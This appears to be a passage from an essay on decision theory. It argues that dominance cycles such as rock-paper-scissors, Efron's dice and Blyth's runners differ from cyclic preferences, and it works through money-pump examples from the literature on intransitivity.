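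Those preferences run the wrong way. If the player must choose between paper and rock, the opponent has scissors, and rock is the winning choice. The correct choices are rock over paper, paper over scissors and scissors over rock. They also look like a loop, but the opponent's move is different each time. Writing that move into the options gives six of them:

- Rock against scissors, paper against rock and scissors against paper each pay 1.
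- Paper against scissors, scissors against rock and rock against paper each pay −1.

The player prefers any win, such as rock against scissors, to any loss, such as rock against paper, and is indifferent among wins and among losses. A preference cycle appears only if one ignores the opponent's move and so treats "rock against scissors" and "rock against paper" as the same option.

This mistake does not affect Klimenko's mathematical results. His propositions hold for any relation of the right form, whether it represents victories or preferences, and his equations give all three moves the same score when the opponent plays each equally often. But he also argues that cyclic human preferences can be perfectly logical, and the game does not support that claim. He has to rely on his other examples, such as safety regulations for the manager of an industrial site. In a fire, the regulations favour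 monitoring over evacuating, fighting the fire over monitoring, and evacuating over fighting the fire. Klimenko acknowledges that even here, the possibility of fighting the fire adds information about the danger and affects how one judges the other two options.

The symbol also changes meaning in *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson, Pritam and Prokopenko, 2026). The paper introduces it as "is strictly preferred to" and a page later uses it for "beats", which turns the rules of rock-paper-scissors into a preference cycle. The paper calls this cycle "valid", in contrast to the "contradictory" cycles that arise when one assumes that preferences are transitive. "Valid" here means only that the cycle occurs where nobody has assumed transitivity, but a reader could easily take it to mean that such preferences are reasonable, especially since the same passage mentions money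 pumps.

They add that the rules would work equally well in reverse, with rock beating paper, paper beating scissors and scissors beating rock. That is true of the game, but a person who reversed a cycle in her preferences would gain nothing, since an exploiter could make the same trades in the opposite order.

The paper uses rock-paper-scissors only to illustrate a cycle without a contradiction. Another cyclic relation would have worked as well, and none of the theorems depends on the example. The paper represents the possible rankings of three alternatives, together with the cycles, as surfaces. Contradictory cycles give surfaces, such as the Klein bottle, on which "clockwise" cannot be defined consistently. The paper then uses this to restate Arrow's theorem, a result about the limits of voting methods.

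A group of papers on quantum game theory, which models players' choices with the mathematics of quantum mechanics, mixes dominance and preference most broadly. *Transitivity vs. Intransitivity in decision making process* (Makowski, 2009) introduces a single relation symbol and then discusses the money pump, sports results, stone-scissors-paper, dice, three species of fungus that replace one another, and bees choosing between flowers. *Do Classical (or Quantum) Transitive Preferences Always Result in Indifferent Divisions?* (Makowski, Piotrowski and Sładkowski, 2015) adds lizards to a similar list and combines the two ideas in a relation of "superiority or domination (preference)". Only the bees and the victim of the money pump are choosing anything. Teams, dice and fungi defeat or displace one another, and their cycles would exist even if no agent preferred any of them.

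The results in these papers are about a cat that must choose between foods, rather than about strategies. The model comes from Piotrowski and Makowski's *Cat's Dilemma*, which begins with strategies that prevail over one another and moves in the next paragraph to the things we like. They take the cat from the diary of Hugo Steinhaus, who recorded that an experimenter called Pitts had found a cat that chose fish over meat, meat over milk and milk over fish. In the model, the cat repeatedly chooses between two of the three foods and aims to eat all three equally often. If each pair comes up equally often, Pitts's pattern achieves this, because the cat chooses each food from exactly one pair. A cat that always put fish first, meat second and milk last would eat fish two thirds of the time and never drink milk.

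Piotrowski and Makowski also consider pairs that come up at unequal rates. They find that the cat can balance its diet for two thirds of all possible combinations of rates, and can do so with cyclic choices for four ninths. Wherever a balanced diet is possible, the cat can achieve it without cyclic choices, by choosing partly at random. In Makowski's quantum version, at some rates the cat can balance its diet only with cyclic choices.

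Makowski and colleagues then look for a similar result without quantum mechanics, in a game for two cats. The first cat takes one of three foods, the second chooses between the remaining two, and the first then chooses between the food it took and the one the second cat rejected. They conclude that the first cat's final choices must be cyclic for both diets to balance, but their equations also allow the first cat to make its final choice by tossing a fair coin every time.

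These calculations don't use rock-paper-scissors, so the mixed list of examples doesn't affect them. But the conclusions drawn from them depend on another shared word, "prefers". In these models, a cat "prefers" whichever food it chooses more often from a pair. Its goal, however, is a balanced diet, and *Cat's Dilemma* measures balance by the share of the scarcest food. That share is a single number, so the cat's ranking of diets has no cycle. Fish is worth choosing over meat only because of what the cat will eat at other meals.

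A cat with this goal would have no reason to pay to swap fish for milk, milk for meat and meat for fish, because it would end up with the same fish and the same diet. Piotrowski and Makowski conclude that it would be wrong to dismiss intransitive preferences as undesirable. Their model supports a narrower claim, that an agent with transitive preferences over the final results can get what it wants by making cyclic choices.

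## Betting on dice and runners, where sensible choices form a cycle

In rock-paper-scissors, a player's ranking of the moves depends on a guess about the opponent. Bettors who choose between two dice or two runners that will compete with each other don't have to guess, because they know what their choice will face. Their best choices can still form a cycle, which makes it harder to distinguish dominance cycles from cyclic preferences in these bets.

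### Four dice, none of them best

The statistician Bradley Efron designed four six-sided dice with unusual numbers on their faces. Martin Gardner described them in his *Scientific American* column in 1970, according to the psychologist Poddiakov, who argues in *Are mathematicians, physicists and biologists irrational?* that rational choices need not be transitive.

| Die | Faces | Average roll |
|---|---|---|
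| **A** | 4, 4, 4, 4, 0, 0 | 2.67 |
| **B** | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |
| **C** | 6, 6, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 3.33 |
| **D** | 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1 | 3 |

Two players roll one die each, and the higher number wins. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3:

- A beats B whenever A shows a 4, which it does on four faces out of six.
- B beats C whenever C shows a 2, also on four faces out of six.
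- C beats D if C shows a 6 (probability 1/3), or if C shows a 2 and D shows a 1 (2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3).
- D beats A if D shows a 5 (probability 1/2), or if D shows a 1 and A shows a 0 (1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6).

Whichever die one player takes, the other can therefore find one that wins two games in three.

A beats B even though its average roll is lower. It wins by 1 point two thirds of the time and loses by 3 points one third of the time, so on average it finishes a third of a point behind. The cycle appears only because a narrow win counts as much as a wide one. If the contest were scored by average margin, there would be no cycle, because the average margin between two dice is always the difference between their average rolls.

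Which die a player should choose therefore depends on how the game pays. Suppose she picks a die, rolls it once and receives that number of dollars. If she cares about her average winnings, she ranks C first, B and D equal second and A last. She would choose B over A even though A usually rolls higher.

Now suppose that she picks one of two dice, a rival takes the other, and the higher roll wins $100. She should pick A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over A. These choices form a cycle, and any other choice would win less often. But her rival holds a different die each time. If the rival always had B, she could rank the other three dice by how often they win, with A at two thirds of the time, D at half and C at one third.

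The cycle doesn't require dice with different averages. Finkelstein and Thorp (2006), in *Nontransitive Dice With Equal Means*, study dice with n sides, numbered from 1 to n with repeats allowed, whose faces add up to the same total as those of a standard die. With four sides, there are four such dice besides the standard one, all with an average of 2.5, and they form a cycle:

(4, 2, 2, 2) beats (4, 4, 1, 1), which beats (3, 3, 3, 1), which beats (3, 3, 2, 2), which beats (4, 2, 2, 2).

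When (4, 2, 2, 2) is rolled against (4, 4, 1, 1), for example, the first die wins 8 of the 16 equally likely pairs of faces, loses 6 and ties 2, for an advantage of 1/8. The winning die has the same advantage in each of the other three links of the cycle. The standard die breaks even against all four. Someone who receives the number rolled, and cares only about the average, is indifferent among all five dice and so has no strict preferences that could form a cycle.

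Finkelstein and Thorp apply this to ten money managers with the same average return, arranged in a loop so that each is more likely than not to outperform the next in any period when their results differ. A client interested only in average returns has no reason to switch between them. If the client kept switching to whichever manager usually beats the current one, the client would eventually return to the first, having gained nothing and paid a fee for every move. The client would be choosing each new manager because that manager usually beats the previous one, even though this doesn't raise the average return.

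### Three runners

The statistician Colin Blyth described a similar cycle among runners in 1972, which Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, analyse in detail. One of Blyth's sets of numbers shows how such a cycle can arise, if one reads the numbers as minutes taken to run a course:

- Runner A takes 2 minutes on 60% of days and 5 minutes on the rest.
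- Runner B always takes 3 minutes.
- Runner C takes 1 minute on 40% of days and 4 minutes on the rest.

A beats B on A's good days, 60% of the time. B beats C on C's bad days, also 60% of the time. C beats A on C's good days and when both have a bad day, which comes to 40% + (60% × 40%) = 64%. Someone who bets on two-runner races should back A against B, B against C, and C against A.

Blyth called this a paradox, but Bar-Hillel and Margalit disagree. The bettor always prefers the runner more likely to win her the bet, and her choices form a cycle because A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A. "A is a better bet than B" is incomplete until someone specifies the race. A is the better bet when the two race each other, but if C is certain to run and the bettor must back either A or B as C's opponent, B is better because B is more likely to beat C.

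### What the bettor will pay

To show why nobody can pump this bettor, Bar-Hillel and Margalit suppose that A beats B with probability 0.55, B beats C with probability 0.60 and C beats A with probability 0.65. Suppose also that a winning bet pays $100 and that she values a bet at its average winnings. Each race offers two bets, so there are six in all:

| Bet | Chance of winning | Value |
|---|---|---|
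| C to beat A | 0.65 | $65 |
| B to beat C | 0.60 | $60 |
| A to beat B | 0.55 | $55 |
| B to beat A | 0.45 | $45 |
| C to beat B | 0.40 | $40 |
| A to beat C | 0.35 | $35 |

She starts with a bet on A to beat B. A seller who has heard that C usually beats A offers to move her bet to C for a small fee. She refuses, because C isn't in the race. The seller then offers to change the race as well, so that she would be backing C to beat A. She will pay up to $10 for this, since it raises the value of her bet from $55 to $65. If the seller first offers her B to beat C, and then C to beat A, she will pay up to $5 for each change. Either way, she ends up with the best bet available, and the trades stop. She would return to her original bet only if the seller paid her at least $10, so no series of trades she accepts can bring her back to it at a loss.

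A more patient seller might change her runner and her opponent separately. Suppose she starts with a bet on B to beat A. In this table, she pays the most she would be willing to pay for each improvement and receives the least she would accept for each change that makes her bet worse.

| Change | Her new bet | Value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runner, from B to A | A to beat B | $55 | she pays $10 |
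| Opponent, from B to C | A to beat C | $35 | she receives $20 |
| Runner, from A to C | C to beat A | $65 | she pays $30 |
| Opponent, from A to B | C to beat B | $40 | she receives $25 |
| Runner, from C to B | B to beat C | $60 | she pays $20 |
| Opponent, from C to A | B to beat A | $45 | she receives $15 |

She has gone round the cycle of runners and is back where she started, having paid $60 and received $60. Her three payments alone would look like a profitable money pump, but the seller can collect them only by also making the other three changes, which cost the seller $60.

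*Intransitive Machines* (Poddiakov, 2018) describes a mechanical parallel with three sets of gears that have equal weights attached. When the sets are connected in pairs, weight A lifts weight B, B lifts C, and C lifts A. This would not make a perpetual motion machine, because in each pair the falling weight drops further than the other rises, so the pair loses potential energy. Potential energy is a single number, like the value of a bet, and a machine that returned to its starting position would have to regain what it had lost.

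A bookmaker cannot drain the bettor's money by charging her for her choices one match at a time. Suppose team B is certain to beat team A, C to beat B, and A to beat C. Before each match, the bookmaker offers a bet that wins or loses $1 and charges 50 cents for the right to pick the team. The bettor picks B in the first match, C in the second and A in the third. Her choices form a cycle and she pays $1.50 for them, but she wins $3 because each payment buys a winning bet that pays out before the next offer. If the bookmaker instead offered, before any match began, to swap her winning bet on B for a winning bet on C, she would pay nothing for the swap, because each bet is worth $1.

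### The costs that remain

Bar-Hillel and Margalit list two other penalties that usually come with cyclic choices. One is that choices between pairs don't show what to choose from a larger set. With a cycle, every runner loses to some other runner, so none is the obvious pick from all three. But this problem can arise without a cycle. In another of Blyth's examples, three runners finish in these orders:

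- A, B, C with probability 25%
- B, A, C with probability 35%
- C, A, B with probability 40%

A finishes ahead of B 65% of the time and ahead of C 60% of the time, and B finishes ahead of C 60% of the time. In pairwise comparisons, A is the best runner and C the worst, but in a race among all three, C is the most likely winner, at 40%, and A the least likely, at 25%. The best bet is therefore A against either rival alone and C when all three run. The best bet changes because a three-runner race is a different contest, even though the pairwise results don't form a cycle.

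The other penalty does persist, and it comes from the cycle. Whoever sets the schedule can influence the result. With a cycle, an organiser can make any of the three runners the favourite in a two-runner race by choosing the right opponent. If A usually beat both B and C, and B usually beat C, no organiser could do this for C. In a knockout where the favourite was certain to win each race, the organiser could decide the champion, because the runner who sat out the first race would always win. For example, if A and B met first, A would win and then lose to C.

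This matters more to the runners than to the bettor, though she can lose something too. A bookmaker who has to pay the $100 prize would schedule A against B, so that her best bet is worth $55 instead of the $65 possible with another schedule. This loss isn't due to any inconsistency in her preferences, since any bettor would prefer better odds.

### Cyclic choices without cyclic preferences

Bar-Hillel and Margalit explain the bettor's behaviour by separating choices from preferences. A chess player prefers winning to drawing and drawing to losing, but chooses between moves. The choice shows which move the player thinks will lead to the better result, and it is doubtful whether the player has any further preference among moves. Similarly, the bettor prefers $100 to nothing and chooses whichever runner is more likely to bring it.

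They also suggest, cautiously, that preferences might never be intransitive, even though choices sometimes are. They admit that this would be hard to establish, because they can only learn what people prefer from what people choose. If every cycle counted as a cycle of mere choices, no behaviour could be evidence of cyclic preferences, and the woman with the Christmas ornaments would not have cyclic preferences either.

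An observer who only sees which runner the bettor backs in each race will record a cycle. But if the observer also offers to exchange one race for another, he will find that she ranks the six bets from $65 down to $35 and won't pay for a series of trades that returns her to the bet she started with.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. Bar-Hillel and Margalit quote a 1957 textbook by Luce and Raiffa, in which preferences are transitive if an agent who prefers A in a choice between A and B, and B in a choice between B and C, also prefers A in a choice between A and C. If the letters stand for runners, it is correct to call the bettor's preferences intransitive by this definition. But a money pump requires A to be the same option in every choice, so that the agent can give it up and get it back, and bets on A in different races are different options.

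### Poddiakov's challenge

Poddiakov thinks dice like Efron's count against the transitivity axiom. He quotes the psychologist Steven Pinker, who calls intransitivity "the epitome of irrationality", and imagines someone writing an open letter to tell mathematicians to stop inventing intransitive dice and study rational choice theory instead. He argues that since nobody would send such a letter, it must be wrong to treat transitivity as a universal law.

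Poddiakov distinguishes two kinds of options. Some have an objective order, like the gambles in an experiment by Amos Tversky (1969), which ranged from a 7/24 chance of $5 to an 11/24 chance of $4. Their average payoffs rose steadily from $1.46 to $1.83, and Poddiakov agrees that it is a mistake to choose among them in a cycle. Other options, such as intransitive dice, have no such order, and he argues that it is a mistake to choose as if they did. He cites a teacher called Howard, whose students bet their own money on these dice after assuming that one die must be the best.

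He is right about the students, and he has a fair complaint against psychologists who test people only on options that come in a fixed order. A student who always played C, thinking it the best of Efron's dice because it has the highest average roll, would lose two thirds of those games to anyone who picked B. But the student's error comes from the false belief that one die is the favourite against all the others, not from having transitive preferences. A student who preferred winning to losing and knew the odds would pick the right die from every pair.

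Poddiakov's argument also depends on how the transitivity axiom is worded. He takes his wording from a sentence by von Neumann and Morgenstern about whether x "dominates" z whenever x dominates y and y dominates z. Pinker's version is about what a person prefers. Efron's dice violate the first version, because each usually rolls higher than the next around a cycle. Only someone with preferences can violate the second, and a person doesn't violate it by studying the dice or betting on them sensibly.

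One of Poddiakov's arguments uses a game in which players can buy each other's dice before they roll, for example by offering $5 for a rival's die. He suggests that a player who keeps buying the more advantageous die, all the way round the cycle, may end up richer, whereas a money pump would leave the player poorer.

Suppose that Ann has die B, Bob has die A, and the winner of each roll receives $100. Ann pays Bob $5 to swap dice, which raises her chance of winning from 1/3 to 2/3, and they roll. Bob then replaces B with D, which beats A. Ann pays $5 to swap again, and they roll. Bob next replaces A with C, and later D with B, and each time Ann pays $5 to swap before they roll. After four swaps she has B again and has spent $20. But the swaps raised her chance of winning each of the four rolls from 1/3 to 2/3, which adds about $133 to her average winnings, for a net gain of about $113.

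So the purchases can form a cycle and still make money, as Poddiakov claims. The profit comes from Bob, who keeps selling for $5 something worth about $33 to him, and who would refuse if he knew the odds. Ann's preferences contain no cycle, since she always prefers the pair of dice that gives her the better chance of winning.

The result changes if they don't roll until the end. After each swap, Bob replaces his die with one that beats Ann's, and Ann pays another $5 to swap. When she has bought B back and Bob has replaced C with A, she is back where she started but $20 poorer. This resembles a normal money pump, except that Ann agrees to only half of the changes. Each time Bob replaces his die, he cuts her chance of winning from 2/3 to 1/3 without paying her anything. Any player, even one with transitive preferences, can lose money to a rival who is allowed to worsen her position for free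 and then charge her to restore it. If Ann understood the rules, she would wait until just before the roll to buy a swap.

### How finely to describe the options

This defence of the bettor treats "A, against B" and "A, against C" as different options. Splitting options without limit would remove every cycle, and transitivity would then rule out no preferences, so the defence needs a rule about which splits to allow. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, gives the example of Herb, an investor who only wants the highest return. He prefers Fiat shares to Renault shares and Renault to Volkswagen, but he prefers Volkswagen to Fiat because he hates the idea of buying Fiat when he could have Volkswagen. Herb could remove the cycle by splitting Fiat into "Fiat when the alternative is Renault" and "Fiat when the alternative is Volkswagen".

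Broome's test allows a split between two outcomes only if the difference makes it rational to prefer one to the other. His second solution, which has the same effect, allows any split but requires the agent to be indifferent between outcomes that fail the test.

Broome's broader aim was to challenge the view, inspired by David Hume, that no preference is irrational on its own and only inconsistent combinations of preferences can be irrational. Both of his solutions rule out some individual preferences, such as Herb's preference for one kind of Fiat share over the other. Broome concluded that a follower of Hume must either give up this view or accept that transitivity is an empty requirement. *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) reconstructs his argument step by step.

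The bettor passes Broome's test because a bet on A wins 55% of the time against B and 35% of the time against C, so anyone who wants the prize has a reason to prefer betting on A against B. Herb fails the test because the return on Fiat shares is the same whichever other shares he turned down.

Broome's critics concentrate on cases that are less clear. Filipović gives a different motive to Maurice, Broome's traveller who thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could go mountaineering. Maurice would now feel silly if he turned down the mountains and then watched a documentary about them at home. Filipović argues that to decide whether this is a good enough reason to split "staying at home" in two, we must first decide whether Maurice's preference is rational, which is what the test was supposed to determine.

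James Dreier proposed asking the agent about choices that could never arise. For example, Maurice can imagine staying at home without having refused to go mountaineering, although he could never really choose between that and mountaineering. His preferences are cyclic unless he would prefer to stay at home in that case. Filipović objects that Herb could pass this test by having suitable preferences about imaginary share offers. Mamou objects that people whose preferences seem reasonable can fail it, such as a woman who would be happy in Rome if she didn't know that she could have stayed at home. The bettor doesn't need the test, because a bookmaker can offer her a real choice between any two of the six bets.

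Mamou answers that decision theory assumes a description that already includes everything the agent cares about, and tests only whether preferences are consistent under that description. Whether the description is right is a question for a separate theory. Filipović replies that Herb does care which other shares are on offer, so without some further restriction this answer permits his preferences too.

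Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, examine the same strategy in three well-known problem cases. In response, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz suggests keeping the rule of maximising expected utility and restricting what an outcome's utility can depend on. Baccelli and Mongin think this would be "utterly unpractical" for models of regret, and Schwarz grants that they may be right. For the races, though, such a restriction is easy to write down. A bet's utility depends only on whether it wins.

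Filipović prefers to describe options coarsely, as things that a person can choose, exchange and end up with regardless of what else was on offer. Described this way, Maurice's preferences are cyclic, but Filipović accepts that they may still be rational, so transitivity is not required in every situation. The bettor needs "A to beat B" and "A to beat C" to count as different options, and they do even by this strict standard. Each is a betting slip that she can buy, sell and keep, and each pays the same whatever other slips the bookmaker had for sale.

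That also protects her from an exploiter who can get Maurice to pay. Once Maurice has settled at home, merely offering him mountaineering makes staying there cowardly, so he will pay to leave. Broome says this is like stealing Maurice's shirt and selling it back to him, so it proves nothing about his rationality. Filipović answers that the exploiter has used no trick or secret knowledge, and that if transitive preferences have any practical value, they should protect people from this sort of trade. The bettor is safe whoever is right, because offering her a bet on C doesn't put C in her race. To turn "A to beat B" into "A to beat C", the seller would have to steal the first slip or pay her at least $20 for the exchange.

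Transitivity still rules out some preferences when it applies to the slips. Suppose another bettor prefers "A to beat B" to "B to beat C", "B to beat C" to "C to beat A", and "C to beat A" to "A to beat B". A seller could charge this bettor $1 for each swap to a preferred slip, and after three swaps the bettor would hold the original slip and be $3 poorer. Describing the races in full would not prevent this money pump.

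Edward, in *Transitivity of preferences and well-known counterexamples*, groups the following case with the runners, but it belongs with this second bettor. A princess must marry one of three princes and will have a choice of two. She decides to pick whichever would be more likely to beat the other in a boxing match. Each pair has fought ten times. Prince A won every fight against B, B won every fight against C, and C won every fight against A. Edward considers her preferences rational, given her way of choosing. But unlike the bettor, she wins nothing when a prince wins a fight, and no fight will take place. (Blyth's diner, who chooses between pies by a similar rule, is in the same position.) Prince A is the same husband whether she turned down B or C. If she were engaged to B, a matchmaker could charge her to exchange B for A, A for C and C for B, and she would be engaged to B again after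 paying three fees.

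## Agents who prefer whichever option wins the pairwise comparison

The princess bases her preferences among potential husbands on the princes' boxing records. Any agent can form preferences in a similar way by following a rule to prefer X to Y whenever X beats Y. If the options form a dominance cycle, an agent that follows such a rule has cyclic preferences. These rules differ in what counts as beating, and the agent's defence against a money pump also varies with the rule.

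### Preferring the more likely winner

The probable-winner rule chooses, from each pair, the option more likely to give the higher result. Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, illustrate it with a scenario by David Butler and Pavlo Blavatskyy about three independent portfolios:

- A returns $4 million with probability 2/3 and $1 million with probability 1/3.
- B always returns $3 million.
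- C returns $5 million with probability 1/3 and $2 million with probability 2/3.

A outperforms B with probability 2/3, and B outperforms C with the same probability. C outperforms A if C returns $5 million (probability 1/3), or if C returns $2 million and A returns $1 million (2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9), so the total probability is 5/9. An agent who follows the rule therefore prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, although all three portfolios return $3 million on average.

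Butler and Blavatskyy defend cyclic preferences with a scenario in which a fund manager rewards the broker whose portfolio outperforms the alternative. A broker who picked A over B and B over C, then relied on transitivity and picked A over C, would win the last reward with probability 4/9 instead of the 5/9 that picking C would give. They are right about the broker, but the broker is choosing among different bets, like someone betting on two-runner races, and can rank those bets without a cycle.

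By contrast, an investor who simply keeps the return can be money-pumped if she follows the probable-winner rule. Suppose she owns A. Before any portfolio pays out, a seller can charge her to swap A for C, C for B and B for A. Her return does not depend on the portfolios she gave up, so she ends up with the same A she started with, less three fees.

Butler and Pogrebna cite Pratt (1972) for the objection that probable-winner preferences are unreasonable. They answer that businesses do reward people for winning, and that no theory with a transitivity axiom comes with a warning that it excludes these preferences. The first answer applies only to people who are rewarded for winning. The second is a fair complaint about how economists present their theories, but it gives the investor no reason to care which portfolio comes out ahead.

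Colin Blyth's example of a diner choosing between pies helps show what is wrong with the rule. The numbers below come from Cherry's *Paradoxes*, a set of teaching notes based on a summary of a talk Blyth gave in 1972. The diner scores her enjoyment of each pie from 1 to 6.

| Pie | Enjoyment | Average |
|---|---|---|
| **Apple** | always 3 | 3.00 |
| **Blueberry** | 1 (51% of the time) or 5 (49%) | 2.96 |
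| **Cherry** | 2 (56%), 4 (22%) or 6 (22%) | 3.32 |

Apple beats blueberry 51% of the time and cherry 56% of the time, and cherry beats blueberry 62% of the time. The pairwise preferences contain no cycle. But if all three are available and the diner picks the one most likely to be best, she will choose blueberry, which is best 38% of the time, compared with 33% for cherry and 29% for apple.

A waiter could make money from this reversal. While all three pies are available, the diner will pay a cent to exchange apple for blueberry. If the waiter then says the cherry pie has run out, she will pay another cent to change back. When more cherry pie arrives, he can start again. She ends each round two cents poorer, with apple pie that tastes the same as before.

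The rule goes wrong because it ignores how much better one result is than another. According to the notes, a diner might reasonably disregard the small gap between 51% and 49% because the gap between enjoyment levels of 1 and 5 is so large. This favours Pratt's side whenever the diner wants to enjoy her pie and hasn't bet on which pie wins.

### Preferring the option one would regret less

Regret theory, which Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden put forward in 1982, assumes that people compare what they receive with what the rejected option would have given them. Large shortfalls weigh more than in proportion to their size. Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, gives a formula that covers both regret and the probable-winner rule. In a simplified version, a single event decides what both gambles pay, and the agent values money at face value:

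score of X against Y = the sum of ± p × d^β over all states

Here p is the probability of a state and d is the size of the difference between the two payments in that state. The sign is plus where X pays more and minus where Y pays more, and the agent prefers X if the total is positive. The exponent β determines how much weight larger differences get. If β is 1, the total is the difference between the average payments, so no cycle can arise. If β is above 1, large differences count more than in proportion to their size, as regret theory assumes. As β approaches 0, all differences count equally, and the agent prefers whichever gamble is more likely to pay more, as under the probable-winner rule.

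Three gambles show the effect. Each state has a probability of 1/3.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| **B** | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| **C** | 200 | 300 | 100 |

A pays 100 more than B in states 2 and 3, and 200 less in state 1. B likewise pays 100 more than C in two states and 200 less in the third, and so does C compared with A, but the state with the lower payoff is different in each comparison. Someone who follows the probable-winner rule prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, because the first option in each pair pays more in two of the three states.

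With β = 2, the one difference of 200 outweighs the two differences of 100 in each comparison. B's score against A is (200² − 100² − 100²)/3, or about 6,667, so the agent prefers B to A. The same calculation makes it prefer C to B and A to C. Preferences based on regret therefore also form a cycle, but in the opposite direction. All three gambles offer the same chances of 100, 200 and 300, so if a separate draw determined each gamble's payoff, the agent would be indifferent among them under either rule.

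If such an agent holds A, a seller can try to charge it for swapping A for B, then B for C, then C for A, all before anyone knows the state. Whether this is a real money pump depends on what regret is.

A defender of regret holds that regret is unpleasant and that avoiding it has some value. On this view, owning A after turning down C differs from owning A after turning down B, because different results would cause the owner regret. If the agent could now also regret giving up B and C, the seller has not returned the agent to the starting position.

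The defender can add that an agent who knows the seller will offer all three gambles would not pay to swap. Such an agent can compare each gamble with the best payment available in each state. A pays 200 less than the best in state 1, 100 less in state 2, and matches it in state 3. B and C have the same shortfalls in a different order, so the agent expects equal regret from all three. On this view, the pump works only on people who think about two gambles at a time.

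A critic can reply that this defence requires a feeling, whereas the formula only weighs differences. An agent that uses β = 2 but feels nothing when the state becomes known has no regret to avoid, so the A it ends with is the same to it as the A it started with. The defence also requires the agent to find out what the rejected gamble would have paid. Otherwise the agent may still wonder, but it can't regret a particular loss. The critic's case is strong against an agent that applies the formula mechanically to pairs, but much weaker against a person who will suffer from seeing the wrong state come up, because that person has a reason to avoid the suffering whether or not it is sensible.

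### Preferring the option ahead on more attributes

Counting attributes works like counting states. In an informal experiment that Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe, Kenneth May asked 62 college students to choose between hypothetical marriage partners.

| | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| **B** | intelligent | very good looking | poor |
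| **C** | fairly intelligent | good looking | rich |

A is ahead of B on intelligence and wealth, B is ahead of C on intelligence and looks, and C is ahead of A on looks and wealth. All 17 students with cyclic preferences preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. May took this as evidence that they preferred whichever option was ahead on most attributes.

The shared direction is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors could also produce it. Of the 45 students without a cycle, 21 ranked the candidates A, B, C, in order of intelligence. A student with that ranking who made one slip, choosing C over A, would produce the cycle that May found, while the opposite cycle would take two slips. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, warns more generally that errors can make one cycle more common than the other even if everyone's real preferences are transitive. Slips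 alone might not explain all 17 cycles, but May's data can't rule out that they explain some.

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) suggested that utility theory cannot represent people's preferences in many economic situations, even approximately. His experiment gives limited support to this broad claim, because almost three quarters of the students ranked the candidates in an order that a utility function could represent.

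Preferences can still form a cycle if the agent requires a larger majority. Bar-Hillel and Margalit consider a rule on which an agent prefers one option to another only if it is ahead on at least 11 of 12 equally important attributes. Suppose twelve options rank, from best to worst, in the order 1 to 12 on the first attribute, 2 to 12 and then 1 on the second, 3 to 12 and then 1 and 2 on the third, and so on. Option 1 is ahead of option 2 on every attribute except the second, option 2 is ahead of option 3 on every attribute except the third, and so on, up to option 12, which is ahead of option 1 on every attribute except the first.

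Someone who counts attributes can't defend the cycle by pointing to the rejected option, because candidate A is just as intelligent, plain and well off whichever candidate the student turned down. If the options were jobs or computers, which people can exchange, a seller could keep collecting fees for trades around the cycle from anyone who kept applying the rule. But Bar-Hillel and Margalit note that people can weigh one attribute against another, and are more inclined to do so when they notice a cycle and want to escape it. A seller might therefore collect only a few fees before the customer started weighing attributes.

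Baumann (2022), in *Rational Intransitive Preferences*, argues that some cycles of this kind are rational. Fred can buy pizza for $2, spaghetti for $4 or saltimbocca, a veal dish, for $6. An extra $2 hardly matters to him, but an extra $4 does. Baumann gives each difference a number:

| Fred's choice | Difference in taste | Difference in price | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spaghetti over pizza | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
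| Saltimbocca over spaghetti | +0.3 | −0.001 | +0.299 |
| Pizza over saltimbocca | −0.6 | +0.799 | +0.199 |

Baumann attributes Fred's preferences to two ordinary features of human choice. Fred cares about more than one attribute, and his concern about price doesn't grow in proportion to the price difference. Baumann argues that since Fred can't do better in this situation, it is false that he ought to. He does not extend this defence to someone who cares only about the taste of fruits but whose preferences among them still form a cycle.

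But a seller can make money from Fred. Suppose Fred has a voucher for pizza, and an extra cent doesn't noticeably affect any of his choices. He pays $2.01 to exchange it for spaghetti and $2.01 to exchange that for saltimbocca, and then accepts $3.99 to go back to pizza. He has lost three cents. Baumann's claim that Fred can't do better is therefore doubtful. Fred could add up the small price differences before acting on each of them, although he would have to change how he weighs prices, which Baumann treats as given.

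### How many cycles could arise by chance

People who don't follow any of these rules can also choose in cycles, so an experimenter needs to know how many cycles chance could produce. Rubinstein and Segal (2012), in *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons*, study an agent that compares two gambles by imagining one result of each and choosing the gamble with the higher result. It draws new results for every comparison and has no lasting preferences. If x, y and z are the chances that a result of A is higher than one of B, B higher than C, and C higher than A, with no ties, then

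probability of a cycle = xyz + (1 − x)(1 − y)(1 − z).

The first term is the chance of choosing A over B, B over C and C over A, and the second is the chance of the reverse cycle. For the three portfolios, x and y are 2/3 and z is 5/9, which gives 20/81 + 4/81 = 8/27, or about 30%. Rubinstein and Segal prove that no three gambles can give a higher chance. They show that moving probability from one prize to another can reduce any example to one sure payment and two gambles with two prizes each, without lowering the chance of a cycle. In an example of that form, the chance is at most 8/27.

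Another possibility is that people have several transitive rankings in mind and pick one at random for each comparison. The limit is then 1/3. An agent reaches it if the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B are equally likely. Each link in the cycle then has a chance of 2/3, so the total is 8/27 for one direction and 1/27 for the other. (Butler and Pogrebna give 8/27 as the limit for this case, which leaves out the reverse cycle.)

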